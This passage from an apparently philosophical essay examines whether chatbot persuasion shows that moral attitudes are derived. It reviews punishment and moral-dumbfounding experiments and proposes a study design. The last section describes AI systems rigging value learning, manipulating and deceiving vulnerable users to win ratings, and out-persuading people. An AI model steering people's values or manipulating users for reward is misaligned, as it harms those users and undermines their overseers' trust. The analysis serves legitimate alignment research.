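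They also conclude that participants did not notice the chatbot was trying to influence them, because they rated the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the one that made small talk. This is weak evidence, because people can like someone and find them convincing while knowing that they are trying to persuade them. With 53 people, the study could also have missed a modest difference in the ratings. Asking participants directly what they thought the chatbot was trying to do would have given better evidence.

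Ratings of deserved punishment changed less consistently. Where the chatbot had urged strictness, the average rose from 3.23 to 3.94 and then to 4.25, and only the total rise was statistically significant. Where it had urged leniency, the average fell from 6.52 to 6.35 and then to 6.23, which could be chance. Teng and colleagues point out that the chatbot's instructions concerned immorality and that judgments about punishment may be separate. But punishment ratings moved in the same direction as immorality ratings, so a larger study might find that the two change together. These results are not good evidence that people's views on what wrongdoers deserve are especially resistant to persuasion.

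### Would the ratings have moved anyway?

The design creates a more serious problem. People's ratings vary from one occasion to the next, as the experiments that asked the same question twice showed. If someone rates an act unusually high, their next rating will probably be lower, and an unusually low rating will probably rise, an effect called *regression to the mean*. The chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was high and for strictness when it was low, so regression would move ratings in the same directions as successful persuasion.

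Averaging over all the undiscussed acts does not solve this, because high ratings that fall and low ratings that rise cancel out. The researchers' combined measure of persuasion has the same weakness. When an act's rating falls from 8 to 7, the measure counts the change as +0.125 if the chatbot had urged leniency about that act, but as −0.125 if the act was not discussed.

In their supplement, Teng and colleagues divide the undiscussed acts by whether their first rating was above or below 5. Immediately after the conversations, ratings of the discussed acts had changed significantly more than those of undiscussed acts in the same range, both toward strictness (p = 0.008) and, with weaker evidence, toward leniency (p = 0.045). Regression to the mean therefore probably does not explain the immediate effects. It would have little influence within five minutes anyway, since people can remember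 their answers.

By the end of the two weeks, undiscussed acts with a high first rating had also received lower ratings (p = 0.005), although nobody had argued for leniency. Ratings of the discussed acts did not fall significantly further during this time, which the researchers take as a sign of lasting persuasion. But they compare the second rating with the third, when the important comparison is between the first and the third.

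To see why, suppose that ratings of discussed acts go from 7.5 to 7.0 to 6.8, while ratings of similar undiscussed acts go from 7.5 to 7.5 to 7.0. The undiscussed acts fall more between the second and third ratings, just as in the supplement, but the chatbot's effect shrinks from 0.5 points to 0.2. In that case, most of the change would have happened without the conversation, only later. Teng and colleagues do not report a test comparing the change from first to last rating between discussed acts and undiscussed acts with similar starting points, so the size of the lasting effect remains uncertain.

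### What follows when similar people reach opposite conclusions?

The study by Lyu and colleagues makes it hard to maintain that these chatbots helped people discover what they would think on reflection, as someone who accepts the inference from persuadability might say. Random assignment made the two groups similar at the start, so ideal reflection should lead them to similar judgments. But their judgments were further apart after the conversations.

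Suppose each group has 100 members, and after the conversations 60 people in the duty group and 35 in the consequences group say it is wrong to kill one person to save five. Suppose also that the same number in each group would say this after sound reflection. If that number is 60, at least 25 people in the consequences group now hold a judgment they would not hold on reflection. If it is 35, at least 25 people in the duty group do. If it is 50, at least 10 people in the duty group and 15 in the consequences group do. Whatever the number is, the total across the two groups is at least 25.

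The argument leaves open which chatbot misled people, and one of them may have helped everyone it talked to. Both changed people's judgments, so we cannot identify the misleading one by its success alone. With conspiracy theories we can usually find out by checking whether the government did what it is accused of, but we cannot check in the same way whether it is right to kill one person to save five.

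The inference also leads to conflicting predictions. The duty chatbot persuaded some people to give up their willingness to sacrifice one person, so by this inference their willingness was not terminal and would fall away on reflection. The other chatbot persuaded some people to give up their refusal, so the same would be true of the refusal. Both attitudes could be derived, but if the people are alike, they can't lose both on reflection unless they would end up with no view on the question.

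A defender could answer that reasonable procedures for reflection can lead to different views, and that each chatbot guided people through a reasonable procedure. But then persuasion by one chatbot does not show that a person would reach the same view through the other chatbot's procedure.

The study by Teng and colleagues does not support this argument in the same way. Their chatbot steered the same people towards both leniency and strictness, but for different acts, and someone can consistently become more lenient about a rude student and stricter about a biased judge. The chatbot also always pushed ratings towards the middle, so the ratings of two people who began at 3 and 7 would usually have moved closer together, as they might if both people were approaching the same considered judgment.

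### Does it matter how long the change lasts?

Lasting change can seem like a sign of real insight. The follow-up results vary a lot. For the two moral studies, the table shows the average change at follow-up as a share of the average change right after the conversation.

| Study | What changed | Time of follow-up | Share of the immediate change that was left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues (2024) | Belief in a conspiracy theory | Two months | Nearly all |
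| Hackenburg and colleagues | Political opinions | One month | 36–42% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Aversion to harm (D) | Two weeks | 72% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Concern for consequences (U) | Two weeks | 81% |
| Teng and colleagues | Ratings of immoral acts | Two weeks | Over 100%, without allowing for regression to the mean |

Lyu and colleagues suggest that changes in U may last longer than changes in D, because only the decline in D was statistically significant. But the two scores declined by similar amounts (0.16 and 0.23), and the study does not show that the difference between these declines is more than chance. Teng and colleagues suggest that influence from AI may last longer than influence from other people, because an earlier study found that conformity to others' opinions wore off within about three days. That study used a different task, and neither experiment compared a chatbot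 with a human.

The longest-lasting change in the table came from conversations in which nearly all the claims were true. But the table can't show whether insight outlasts manipulation, because the studies differ in topic, method and length of follow-up, and no row shows what happens to a belief that an AI deliberately planted. Costello and colleagues corrected their participants as soon as they had measured the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory, as they were ethically bound to do, so nobody knows how long those false beliefs would have lasted.

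Some unsound changes will probably last. A person may remember a conclusion long after forgetting where it came from, and keep it because nobody challenges it. The tablet reversed people's political answers without presenting any argument, yet some of the changes were still there a week later. Insight can also fade. A woman might understand a good argument for mercy but return to her old view within two weeks because all her friends still talk the way she used to.

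Lasting change rules out some explanations, such as a passing mood or a wish to be polite to the chatbot. Beyond that, its value as evidence of insight depends on how much more likely a change is to last if it came from insight than if it came from manipulation. Suppose 70% of changes based on insight last two weeks and 50% of changes based on manipulation do. The likelihood ratio is then 1.4, so if we began by thinking the two equally likely, learning that a change had lasted two weeks would raise the probability of insight only from 50% to 58%.

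Correcting false claims seems to separate the two better than waiting does. When a second conversation corrected what the model had said in favour of a conspiracy theory, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In the experiment with the four newer models, corrections again reversed the effect of arguing for a theory, but did not reverse the effect of arguing against one. The corrections were also persuasive messages from an AI, though, which may be why belief fell below its starting point. And the duty chatbot may have made no false claims to correct, and may only have argued that one consideration matters more than another.

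### Did only the weights change?

A defender of the inference could object that nobody in these moral experiments lost a terminal attitude. Most people presumably think it bad to kill someone and good to save lives, and may hold both attitudes for their own sake. On this view, the duty chatbot only made the first attitude more important to participants, and the other chatbot only made the second more important.

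In a simple example, a woman gives a weight of 6 to not killing and a weight of 1 to each life. If killing one person saves five, four more people survive, which counts for 4. Since 6 is more than 4, she refuses. After a conversation about consequences, she gives each life a weight of 2. The four lives now count for 8, so she accepts the killing. She still thinks killing is bad, and she still gives not killing a weight of 6.

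This is a plausible reading of the first study by Lyu and colleagues, in which each chatbot raised one score without reliably lowering the other. If this reading is right, the study does not show that a chatbot can talk people out of a terminal attitude. We would need other evidence for that, such as cases like that of the man whom the sect turned against his sister.

The inference still fails on this reading. The woman still holds her objection to killing for its own sake, though someone who knew only her two answers might conclude that it had never been fundamental. Her overall judgment that this killing would be wrong was derived, since it depended on what she valued and how much. To predict whether she would return to that judgment on reflection, we would need to know how she would then balance her values. The two chatbots shifted this balance in opposite directions for similar people,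 so they cannot both have moved the average person closer to the balance that person would settle on.

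## What evidence would show that an attitude rests on other beliefs?

The woman who accepted the killing after a conversation about consequences still objected to killing in itself, but nobody could have known this from her two answers. To test whether an attitude is terminal, researchers can take away a belief that seems to support it, or keep asking the person for reasons until she has none left. Telling her how she was persuaded, or letting her hear the best case on each side, mainly tests whether the attitude would survive extrapolation.

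### Taking away the support

If a man wants murderers to suffer only because he believes it deters others, we would expect him to stop wanting it when he comes to believe that it deters nobody, and to want it again if he later decides that it does. We would not expect these changes in belief to affect the attitude of someone who wants murderers to suffer for its own sake.

*Why Do We Punish?* (Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson, 2002) describes an early result of this kind. In several studies, people most often gave deterrence as their reason for capital punishment. But when the psychologists Ellsworth and Ross showed believers in deterrence evidence that it does not work, the believers' attitudes to capital punishment stayed the same.

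Carlsmith and colleagues used a less direct method in their own experiments, varying the facts of the crime rather than people's beliefs about deterrence. Someone who punishes to deter should care how likely offenders are to be caught, because the deterrent effect on a calculating criminal is roughly the chance of getting caught multiplied by the sentence. If that chance falls from 50% to 10%, the sentence has to be five times as long to have the same effect. Someone who punishes according to desert should ignore the chance of detection and consider the harm and the motive.

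In the first experiment, 336 Princeton students each read about one crime and rated how severe the punishment should be, from 1 to 7. In some versions, the offender had embezzled money or illegally dumped toxic waste. In others, he had embezzled money to help underpaid factory workers overseas or to pay for gambling debts and a lavish life. The researchers also varied how hard such crimes were to detect, or how much publicity the sentence would get, because both are relevant to deterrence. The average rating was 4.1 for the less blameworthy offenders and 5.4 for the more blameworthy ones. Varying detection or publicity changed the average by only about 0.1.

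A second experiment, with 329 students, combined these differences to create a stronger contrast. Blameworthiness now raised the average from 2.9 to 5.0. Detection and publicity again made no reliable difference, although the students had clearly noticed them.

What people say about punishment can differ from how they punish. In a third experiment, 351 students said how much a company should spend on catching an embezzler and on preventing similar crimes. They favoured prevention (5.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2), but the sentences they gave depended on the embezzler's motive and not on how hard the crime was to detect. According to the paper's abstract, participants strongly preferred deterrence theory, but when asked directly they rated desert theory somewhat higher (5.4 compared with 4.7). In *On Justifying Punishment*, Carlsmith (2008) found a similar mismatch in two nationally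 representative samples, where people supported laws based on deterrence in the abstract but rejected their consequences. He told Science News (*Why people punish*) that people "don't seem to know why they punish".

These experiments could also mean that people want to deter crime but are bad at it. A result from the second experiment supports this reading. In it, 96 students sentenced the offender again, once according to desert and once according to deterrence. The instructions explained that deterrence requires heavier sentences for crimes that are hard to detect. The students raised the average sentence from 3.8 to 4.8 when thinking about deterrence, but Carlsmith and colleagues report that they did so whatever the facts of the case. If people ignore detection even when they are trying to deter, then ignoring it in their original sentences is weak evidence that they had some other aim.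 The sentences they gave for desert are stronger evidence, because the average (3.7) nearly matched the original one. But some students may have assumed that their original sentence was what the offender deserved.

Preventing crime by locking up dangerous people is a different aim from deterrence, and easier to act on. In *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment*, Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson (2000) tested whether people punish for this reason by varying how likely an offender was to offend again. The sentences people chose rose with the seriousness of the crime but not with this risk. The exception was a case where a brain tumour had caused the violence, and people did want to lock the man up to prevent further harm. So they could take danger into account, but seem to have set it aside when they thought the offender was to blame.

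Together, these results make it unlikely that the students' sentences depended mainly on a belief about preventing crime. They don't show that the students thought suffering was good in itself. Someone might punish people according to what they deserve because they believe that God commands proportionate punishment, or that victims cannot recover without it. Removing a belief can show that an attitude depends on it, but if the attitude survives, this shows only that it does not depend on that belief alone.

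An attitude can rest on several beliefs, each sufficient to sustain it. Suppose a woman wants murderers to suffer because she believes it deters others and because she believes her scripture demands it, and either reason would be enough for her. If she gave up only one of these beliefs, she would keep her attitude because of the other. A researcher who removed one belief at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that her attitude was terminal. He would have to remove both at once to see that it depended on them.

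### Running out of reasons

A researcher who doesn't know which beliefs support an attitude can ask the person to name them, and answer each one until she has none left. *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) reports an experiment of this kind with about 30 students at the University of Virginia. In its best-known story, the siblings Julie and Mark decide to have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy the sex, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards.

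When students condemned the act, an interviewer played devil's advocate and pointed to the details that ruled out harm. The share of students who thought the act was acceptable rose from 20% to 32% by the end. Many of the others dropped their reasons and said that they just knew it was wrong. The researchers called this *moral dumbfounding*, the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons. In an interview with Sommers (2005), Jonathan Haidt said that people hold such beliefs with "no need of support from" the justifications they give.

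If he is right, dumbfounding looks like good evidence that an attitude is terminal. Someone who disapproved because she thought the siblings were in danger should stop once she accepts that they weren't, but someone who disapproves of incest for its own sake has no reason to.

A reader who condemns the sex between the siblings in the Julie and Mark story may never have accepted that it was harmless. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) asked 24 students to rate how believable they found the story's claims, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 25 for the claim that the sex would not damage the siblings' relationship and 20 for the claim that it would have no bad consequences.

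In a second study, researchers interviewed 28 students much as the original researchers had. Of the 21 who disapproved of the act, none changed their minds, and 15 appeared dumbfounded, saying at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 said they could not believe that the act would have no bad consequences. The interviewer pointed out to 17 of them that this was inconsistent with dropping their reasons, and all 17 agreed that they should not have done so. Most explained that they had felt under pressure, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm could follow.

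A third study looked for people who really had no reasons for their judgment. Of 53 students, 14 believed the siblings had done no harm and held that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 had nonetheless condemned the act. In interviews, one withdrew the judgment, one withdrew the principle, and one explained that he had only been reporting what society thinks. The fourth was the only one of the 53 students who remained dumbfounded.

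Royzman and colleagues' objection to the original dumbfounding experiment is serious, but it doesn't show that terminal attitudes are rare. They counted someone as having a reason if she thought that breaking a moral norm is wrong even when it harms nobody. Anyone who condemns incest for its own sake would probably agree with that. She isn't dumbfounded, since "because it's incest" is her reason, but her attitude is still terminal.

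When researchers asked people with this view for a further reason, about 71% of the reasons given concerned bad consequences for society. The researchers suggest that few students may be "deontologists all the way down", meaning people for whom a moral rule rests on nothing else. But asking for a further reason encourages people to produce one, and the review *Moral judgment as information processing* explains that moral judgments can influence the reasoning that follows them.

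Royzman and colleagues accept that some students may have expected the siblings to suffer because they already thought the act was wrong. This made little difference to their argument, because those students could still give a reason for their judgment. But if a student believes the act is harmful because she disapproves of it, her disapproval is not derived from that belief and should remain if she gives the belief up.

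Later work has found more dumbfounding than Royzman and colleagues did. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave up to four stories each to three groups: people in China, people in India, and people from a mixture of countries, mostly in the Middle East and North Africa. After three counterarguments, participants could say that the act was not wrong, that it was wrong and they had a reason, or that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. In each group, between 39% and 50% chose the last answer at least once. McHugh and colleagues also argue that the 2015 study excluded too many people. They put its rate of wrongful exclusions at 50%, and report that with better criteria 17–19% of participants were dumbfounded by the story about the siblings.

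Even these answers are hard to interpret. In India, 26% said they could not think of a reason why it was wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, although the obvious reason is that it kills him. They may have meant that they could not answer the counterarguments. McHugh and colleagues explain dumbfounding as the result of habit, in which people learn to treat taboo acts as wrong without discussing why, until the judgment becomes automatic. A person with such a habit may have no belief that supports the judgment, but she may not care about the matter for its own sake either.

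A better interviewer would accept "it is wrong in itself" as a complete answer, check what the person believes about the facts, and avoid pressing her to give up any of her views. If she then runs out of reasons but keeps her view, that is some evidence that it is terminal. The evidence would be stronger if she also kept her view in cases where the interviewer had removed the reasons most likely to support it.

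### Telling people how someone changed their minds

Suppose a man stops wanting murderers to suffer after talking to a chatbot. A researcher then tells him that the chatbot had instructions to make him more lenient and chose its points accordingly. He may keep his new view if he learned something he still thinks important, or return to the old one if he was only responding to the chatbot's apparent neutrality.

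Some philosophers think that whether an attitude is a person's own depends on its history. Roughly, John Christman's account says that the person must be able to reflect on how they came to have the attitude without feeling alienated from it, and that nothing must be distorting that reflection. Telling the man about the chatbot's instructions gives him the information he needs to reflect in this way.

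A researcher has to examine how a person acquired an attitude as well as ask whether she approves of the process, because the process may also have given her the values she judges it by. In an example from Alfred Mele, a dean wants a philosopher called Beth to work as hard as her colleague Ann, and has brainwashers give Beth Ann's values without her knowledge. Beth may now approve of her devotion to work, and even of how she acquired it, because she is judging with those values. For Mele, it matters whether the process bypassed a person's capacities for control over her own mental life, and whether she could now shed the values it left her with.

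Debriefing experiments, in which researchers explain a deception to their participants, give another reason for caution. In a 1980 experiment by Anderson, Lepper and Ross, described by Royzman and colleagues, participants read invented cases suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. The researchers then told them that the evidence was worthless, but this hardly changed their judgments. So a person may keep a new belief after full disclosure without any good reason for it.

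Going back to the old attitude is not a clearer sign, because disclosure also influences people, and its effect can depend on the wording. The man might reject even a good argument if he is told "the chatbot manipulated you", and might keep accepting a bad one if he is told "the chatbot discussed some considerations with you", though both descriptions could be accurate. The students who said that they should not have dropped their reasons were also responding to an interviewer who had just pointed out an inconsistency, so some of them may have been giving in a second time.

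As a comparison, researchers could give an equally detailed account of a conversation's purpose to people who had heard a balanced discussion, and see how much the account alone changes their answers. They could also ask the man where his old attitude came from. If he rejects the new view because a chatbot steered him towards it, he should consider whether his father or his favourite newspaper steered him towards the old one.

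None of this shows whether the old attitude was terminal. The man might return to it because he wants murderers to suffer for its own sake, or because he remembers what his scripture teaches. The exception is disclosure that corrects a particular claim, such as an invented statistic about deterrence. If he returns to his old view because of that correction, the view depends at least partly on his beliefs about deterrence.

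### Hearing the best case on each side

One-sided persuasion can show how a person's attitude changes under pressure from one side, but not what attitude she would settle on after considering both. To learn that, researchers could give her the strongest case for an attitude and the strongest case against it. A committed supporter would write the first and a committed opponent the second, and each could correct factual errors in the other's case. Half the participants would read the supporting case first, and half the opposing case. The researchers would also vary whether participants knew who had written each case.

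If an attitude is robust, about the same share of people should hold it regardless of which case they read first or who seemed to have written it. Suppose 65% of those who read the case for punishment last say that murderers deserve to suffer, compared with 40% of those who read it first. As with the philosophers who read different wordings, the gap would mean that the order determines the answer for at least 25% of people.

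Equal percentages of retributivists in the two reading orders would be more encouraging, but they could result from changes that cancel out. For example, 10% of people might be retributivists only if they read the case for punishment first, and another 10% only if they read it last. The two writers might also overlook the same considerations, or one might write better than the other. Using several pairs of writers would reduce these problems, and a second session a month later, with the order reversed, would show how many people keep the view they first reached.

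Agreement across all these versions would be good evidence that an attitude survives one kind of reflection, but it would not show what the attitude rests on. Attitudes derived from other beliefs can survive reflection too, and people who value both mercy and retribution for their own sake may never reach a stable view.

### A study of whether wrongdoers deserve to suffer

These methods could be combined in a study of people who agree that murderers deserve to suffer. The survey by Althaus and colleagues could not distinguish those who value the suffering itself from those who value something it brings about. The following design could, for many people:

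1. Participants rate the statement from 1 to 9, and do so again two weeks later in different words. Both versions explain that "suffer" means pain or misery, not remorse. Participants also give their reasons.
2. They read eight short cases about a guilty murderer who will spend his last year either in misery or in comfort, and rate how much better the misery would be. The cases cover every combination of three facts: whether anyone else will hear of it, whether he could hurt anyone again, and whether his victim has relatives who want him to suffer. Anyone who gave a different reason, such as a divine command, also reads a case without that support.
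3. After each case, they say whether they believed the description. An interviewer then asks for their reasons in the case with no supports, and accepts "he deserves it" as an answer.
4. They read the best case on each side, in random order, and rate the original statement again.
5. A random half learn how the order affected other people's answers. Everyone rates the statement once more after a month.

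The ratings in the table are invented to make the predictions concrete.

| Test | Terminal attitude | Derived attitude | Unstable answer | What the test bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question after two weeks | Similar rating | Similar rating | Often changes sides | Whether there is a settled attitude |
| All supports present, then none | Falls a little, such as from 8 to 6 | Falls a lot, such as from 8 to 2 | Changes in no consistent direction | Terminality |
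| Supports put back | Rises a little | Returns to about 8 | Changes in no consistent direction | Terminality |
| Interview about reasons | Ends with "he deserves it" | Names a missing support, or gives up the view | Reasons vary with the questions | Terminality, but only weakly |
| Best case on each side | May stay or fall | Depends on whether the supporting belief holds up | Often follows the last case read | Survival under extrapolation |
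| Disclosure, then a month's wait | May stay or fall | May stay or fall | Likely to change again | Survival under extrapolation |

The eight cases address the problem of spare supports, because someone who has two sufficient reasons will lower her rating only when both are missing. Repeated ratings also let researchers classify individuals, whereas the sentencing experiments compared groups. But participants may answer consistently because they have guessed the study's purpose, so the researchers should spread the cases over several days and mix them with unrelated ones.

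The hardest problem is still that participants may not believe the description they are given. Someone may read that nobody will ever hear of the murderer's misery and still feel that it would deter others. Keeping such answers could lead researchers to mistake a derived attitude for a terminal one, but excluding these participants could remove people who doubt the description because they want him to suffer. Researchers should analyse the results with and without them, and trust the conclusion only if it stays much the same.

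Suppose one man rates the misery at 7 in the case without supports, believes the description and says only that the murderer deserves it. After he reads both arguments, his rating drops to 3, and it is still 3 a month later. His attitude was probably terminal, although it did not survive this kind of reflection. Another man keeps his attitude, but it is derived. His rating falls from 8 to 2 when the supports are removed, and he ends the study at 8 after reading good evidence of deterrence in the argument for punishment.

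## How could an AI that extrapolates people's values steer the result?

Researchers running such a study would choose the cases, the arguments and the length of the wait before anyone took part. An AI that extrapolates people's values would have to make similar choices itself, and make them anew for each person. Through these choices, it could control what someone "would value on reflection" without lying. If the AI must also act on the answer, some answers will be easier to act on than others.

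### Six choices on the way to an answer

Suppose an AI has to work out whether a man who says that murderers deserve to suffer would still think so if he knew more and reflected well. Whether it talks with him or only predicts what he would conclude, it has to do the following:

1. Record his present view. When people describe their values in their own words, they often use slogans such as "Family Values". According to *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), these can express loyalty to a group or stand for a position on something like child welfare, and whoever controls the framing can exploit the ambiguity. "Murderers deserve to suffer" could also be either.
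2. Model the man. The AI has to decide which of his traits belong to him and which only disturb his judgment. His temper could be either.
3. Select facts. He cannot take in everything that anyone knows about crime, so the AI has to leave most of it out.
4. Order and word the facts, although no way of presenting them is neutral.
5. Try arguments on him, or on its model of him.
6. Stop, and treat the view he holds at that moment as his answer.

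The last two choices can decide the outcome even if every argument is fair. Suppose each new argument for mercy has a 3% chance of changing his mind, whatever he has heard before. The chance that at least one succeeds is 26% after ten arguments and 78% after fifty. An AI that tried fifty arguments for mercy and ten for punishment would bias the result towards mercy without saying anything false. Or suppose he is equally likely to favour either view in any given week. If the AI stops as soon as he favours mercy, it has a 97% chance of getting that answer within five weeks.

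### Why steering can pay

An AI may have an incentive to make these choices unfairly if it both finds out what someone values and gets credit for satisfying those values. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that has to learn its reward function, the rule that scores how well it has done, while it is acting. In the paper's main example, a child asks one of her parents whether to become a banker or a doctor, and accepts the answer. Becoming a banker scores 10 and becoming a doctor scores 1. If the child knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", she can choose her career by choosing whom to ask, and she learns nothing from the answer.

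A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent cannot change, on average, what it will end up learning. More exactly, at every point in the process, the agent's choice of what to do next must not affect the average of the reward functions it might end up with, weighted by their probabilities.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change:

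P(reward function | what the agent has seen) = Σ P(reward function | world) × P(world | what the agent has seen), summed over all possible worlds.

The agent can only learn more about which world it is in when it looks around. This is true of an AI looking for Fred's diamond, because looking does not move the diamond.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent can still influence some unriggable ones. Suppose the child thinks each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor". Her choice of which parent to ask then doesn't make "banker" more likely, but it still determines her career if the parents disagree. Similarly, an AI might describe a prison sentence from the point of view of the prisoner or of the victim's daughter, without knowing which description would lead the man to which view. It could not push him toward a chosen view, though its choice of description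 might still settle his answer. Once it can guess how he will respond to each description, the process is riggable.

An AI could raise its score by steering a person's values. In a made-up example, a woman is equally likely to settle on either of two values. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI can satisfy the demanding value to 0.4 and the easy one to 0.9. If it inquires neutrally, its average score is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65. If it steers her towards the easy value and succeeds 95% of the time, its average score is 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.875. The process is riggable because the AI can raise the probability of the easy value from 50% to 95%.

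The higher score does not mean the AI has served her better. Suppose that acting on one value satisfies the other to a degree of only 0.1, and that steering works equally often whichever value she would otherwise have reached. The average result, judged by the value she would have reached under neutral inquiry, then falls from 0.65 to about 0.49.

Steering can raise the AI's average score even if it makes the AI worse at satisfying both values. If steering used up resources and lowered each figure by 0.1, the average score would still be 0.775. In a similar variation by Armstrong and colleagues, the child loses a point by asking the mother, whichever career is right, but asks her anyway.

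An agent can also gain by not asking. Armstrong and colleagues trained a simple program on a small grid, where it could visit either parent to ask about a career, collect money as a banker or collect a stethoscope as a doctor. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor". The program learned to go straight for the money without asking. This scored 4.9 points by its own estimate, because it treated the two careers as equally likely until it asked. It lost 0.1 points under the reward function that both parents would have named. A program that treated the mother's answer as settled in advance went for the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

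The woman's AI could gain in the same way by ending her reflection early. If another week would certainly lead her to the demanding value, the AI gets 0.4 by letting her continue. If it stops her while the two values still count as equally likely and acts on the easy one, it gets 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

These results show what certain rules reward, and the program on the grid was very simple. There is some evidence of similar behaviour in language models. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Real users might respond differently, and the models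 were rewarded for good ratings, not for satisfying values they had extrapolated.

An AI could also gain by making people more predictable. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises this concern about assistants that remember their users and keep adjusting to them. Such an assistant might strengthen a person's existing views instead of leading her to easier ones.

### Whose judgment should count?

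One could try to remove the incentive by specifying which of the woman's values the AI should serve, whether her current values, her future values, or the values she would have after reflection. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) compares eight rules of this kind. In the paper's model, a person's state of mind can change, partly because of what the AI does, and each state of mind has its own way of scoring events.

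In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but he would if he came to believe in them. Suppose the AI's score at each step depends on what Bob thinks at that moment. The AI loses 100 points for showing him the first theory but gains 100 for each later one, so over three or more steps it scores higher by turning him into a conspiracy theorist.

If the score depends only on Bob's initial view, the AI leaves him alone. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule makes the AI keep him that way and lead him back to his old view if he changes his mind.

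Carroll and colleagues place CEV among the rules that treat one way of scoring events as correct. They see nothing wrong with this if it leads to good behaviour, but somebody has to choose which way of scoring to use. An AI that serves the chosen values can also lead the person away from them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life if he had it. An AI that serves his ambition turns him into an unhappy poet who no longer has that ambition.

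Each of the eight rules either encourages influence that people may not want or makes the AI so cautious that it often does nothing. The examples are deliberately small, so they show what each rule would reward but not how often it would do harm.

### What a persuasive AI can do in conversation

To steer people, an AI needs the ability as well as the incentive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after exchanging messages for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human who argued for it. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

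The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and the AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. It also moved opinions by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers and 8.2 points more than ordinary participants. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

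Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Listeners could hardly tell when a persuader was inaccurate. The share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

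Most of the effect faded. In September 2026, 2,782 participants rated the proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An AI that took people's opinions at the end of the conversation as their considered views would have recorded a change nearly seven times as large as the one that lasted.

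The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised an average of about 15 pence more per person than professional fundraisers did. When participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on donations.

The participants were paid volunteers in online studies who talked to strangers, mostly about public policy. They might defend a moral attitude they hold for its own sake more firmly than a view on policy. But an AI assistant could talk to someone every day for years, and the experiments do not show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

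### Does prediction persuade nobody?

A defender of extrapolation could reply that the AI need not talk to anyone. It could predict what the man would conclude, and making that prediction would not change his mind.

If the AI used a model to predict the man's response, it would not have to persuade him, and he would keep his present attitude. But the AI would still have to choose which facts to give the model, in what order, and when to stop. If fifty arguments for mercy would win the man over, an accurate model of him will show the same change. The AI could therefore rig the result without his noticing, since he would not be there to object. If it then told him "this is what you would think if you reflected well", the prediction could persuade him after all.

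Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to protect a prediction from the AI's steering. Suppose people tell an AI to maximise the reward function on a note that someone put in an envelope an hour ago. The AI cannot change what that note says. If they tell it to use the note that will be in the envelope in an hour, the AI can write that note itself. But they could tell it to use the note that would have been there in an hour if they had never switched the AI on. The AI could still write its own note, but that would not change what the envelope would have contained if the AI had stayed off.

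For the man, the corresponding question is what he would have concluded if nobody had switched the AI on. The AI would have no incentive to steer him if it followed the instruction properly and someone had defined what counts as his conclusion. But without the AI, he might never hear the evidence on deterrence and might read the same newspaper for the next twenty years. Carroll and colleagues similarly object to serving the values people would have developed without AI, because the AI could then never help them do better.

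It might be better to ask what he would conclude after a fixed programme of reading and discussion that people wrote before switching the AI on. The AI could still get the answer wrong, but it could not change which answer was correct. The people who wrote the programme would then steer the result through their choices. The researchers in the grid experiment made such a choice when they picked the mother, because the fixed procedure was to ask her and her answer counted as correct by definition.

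### Would idealisation change a fanatic?

Even an honest AI with a fixed programme might predict that someone would remain cruel. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and colleagues argue that idealising people's preferences may leave fanatics' values intact. They use "fanatics" to mean people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and are willing to use any means, including violence.

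A religious fanatic may deny that knowing more should change his beliefs, because he thinks nothing could improve on the word of God. CEV would make him more like the person he wishes to be, but he may wish to be more devout and unwavering rather than more humble or compassionate. Althaus and colleagues suspect that fanatics often want most to see their beliefs vindicated, rather than to find out whether they are true.

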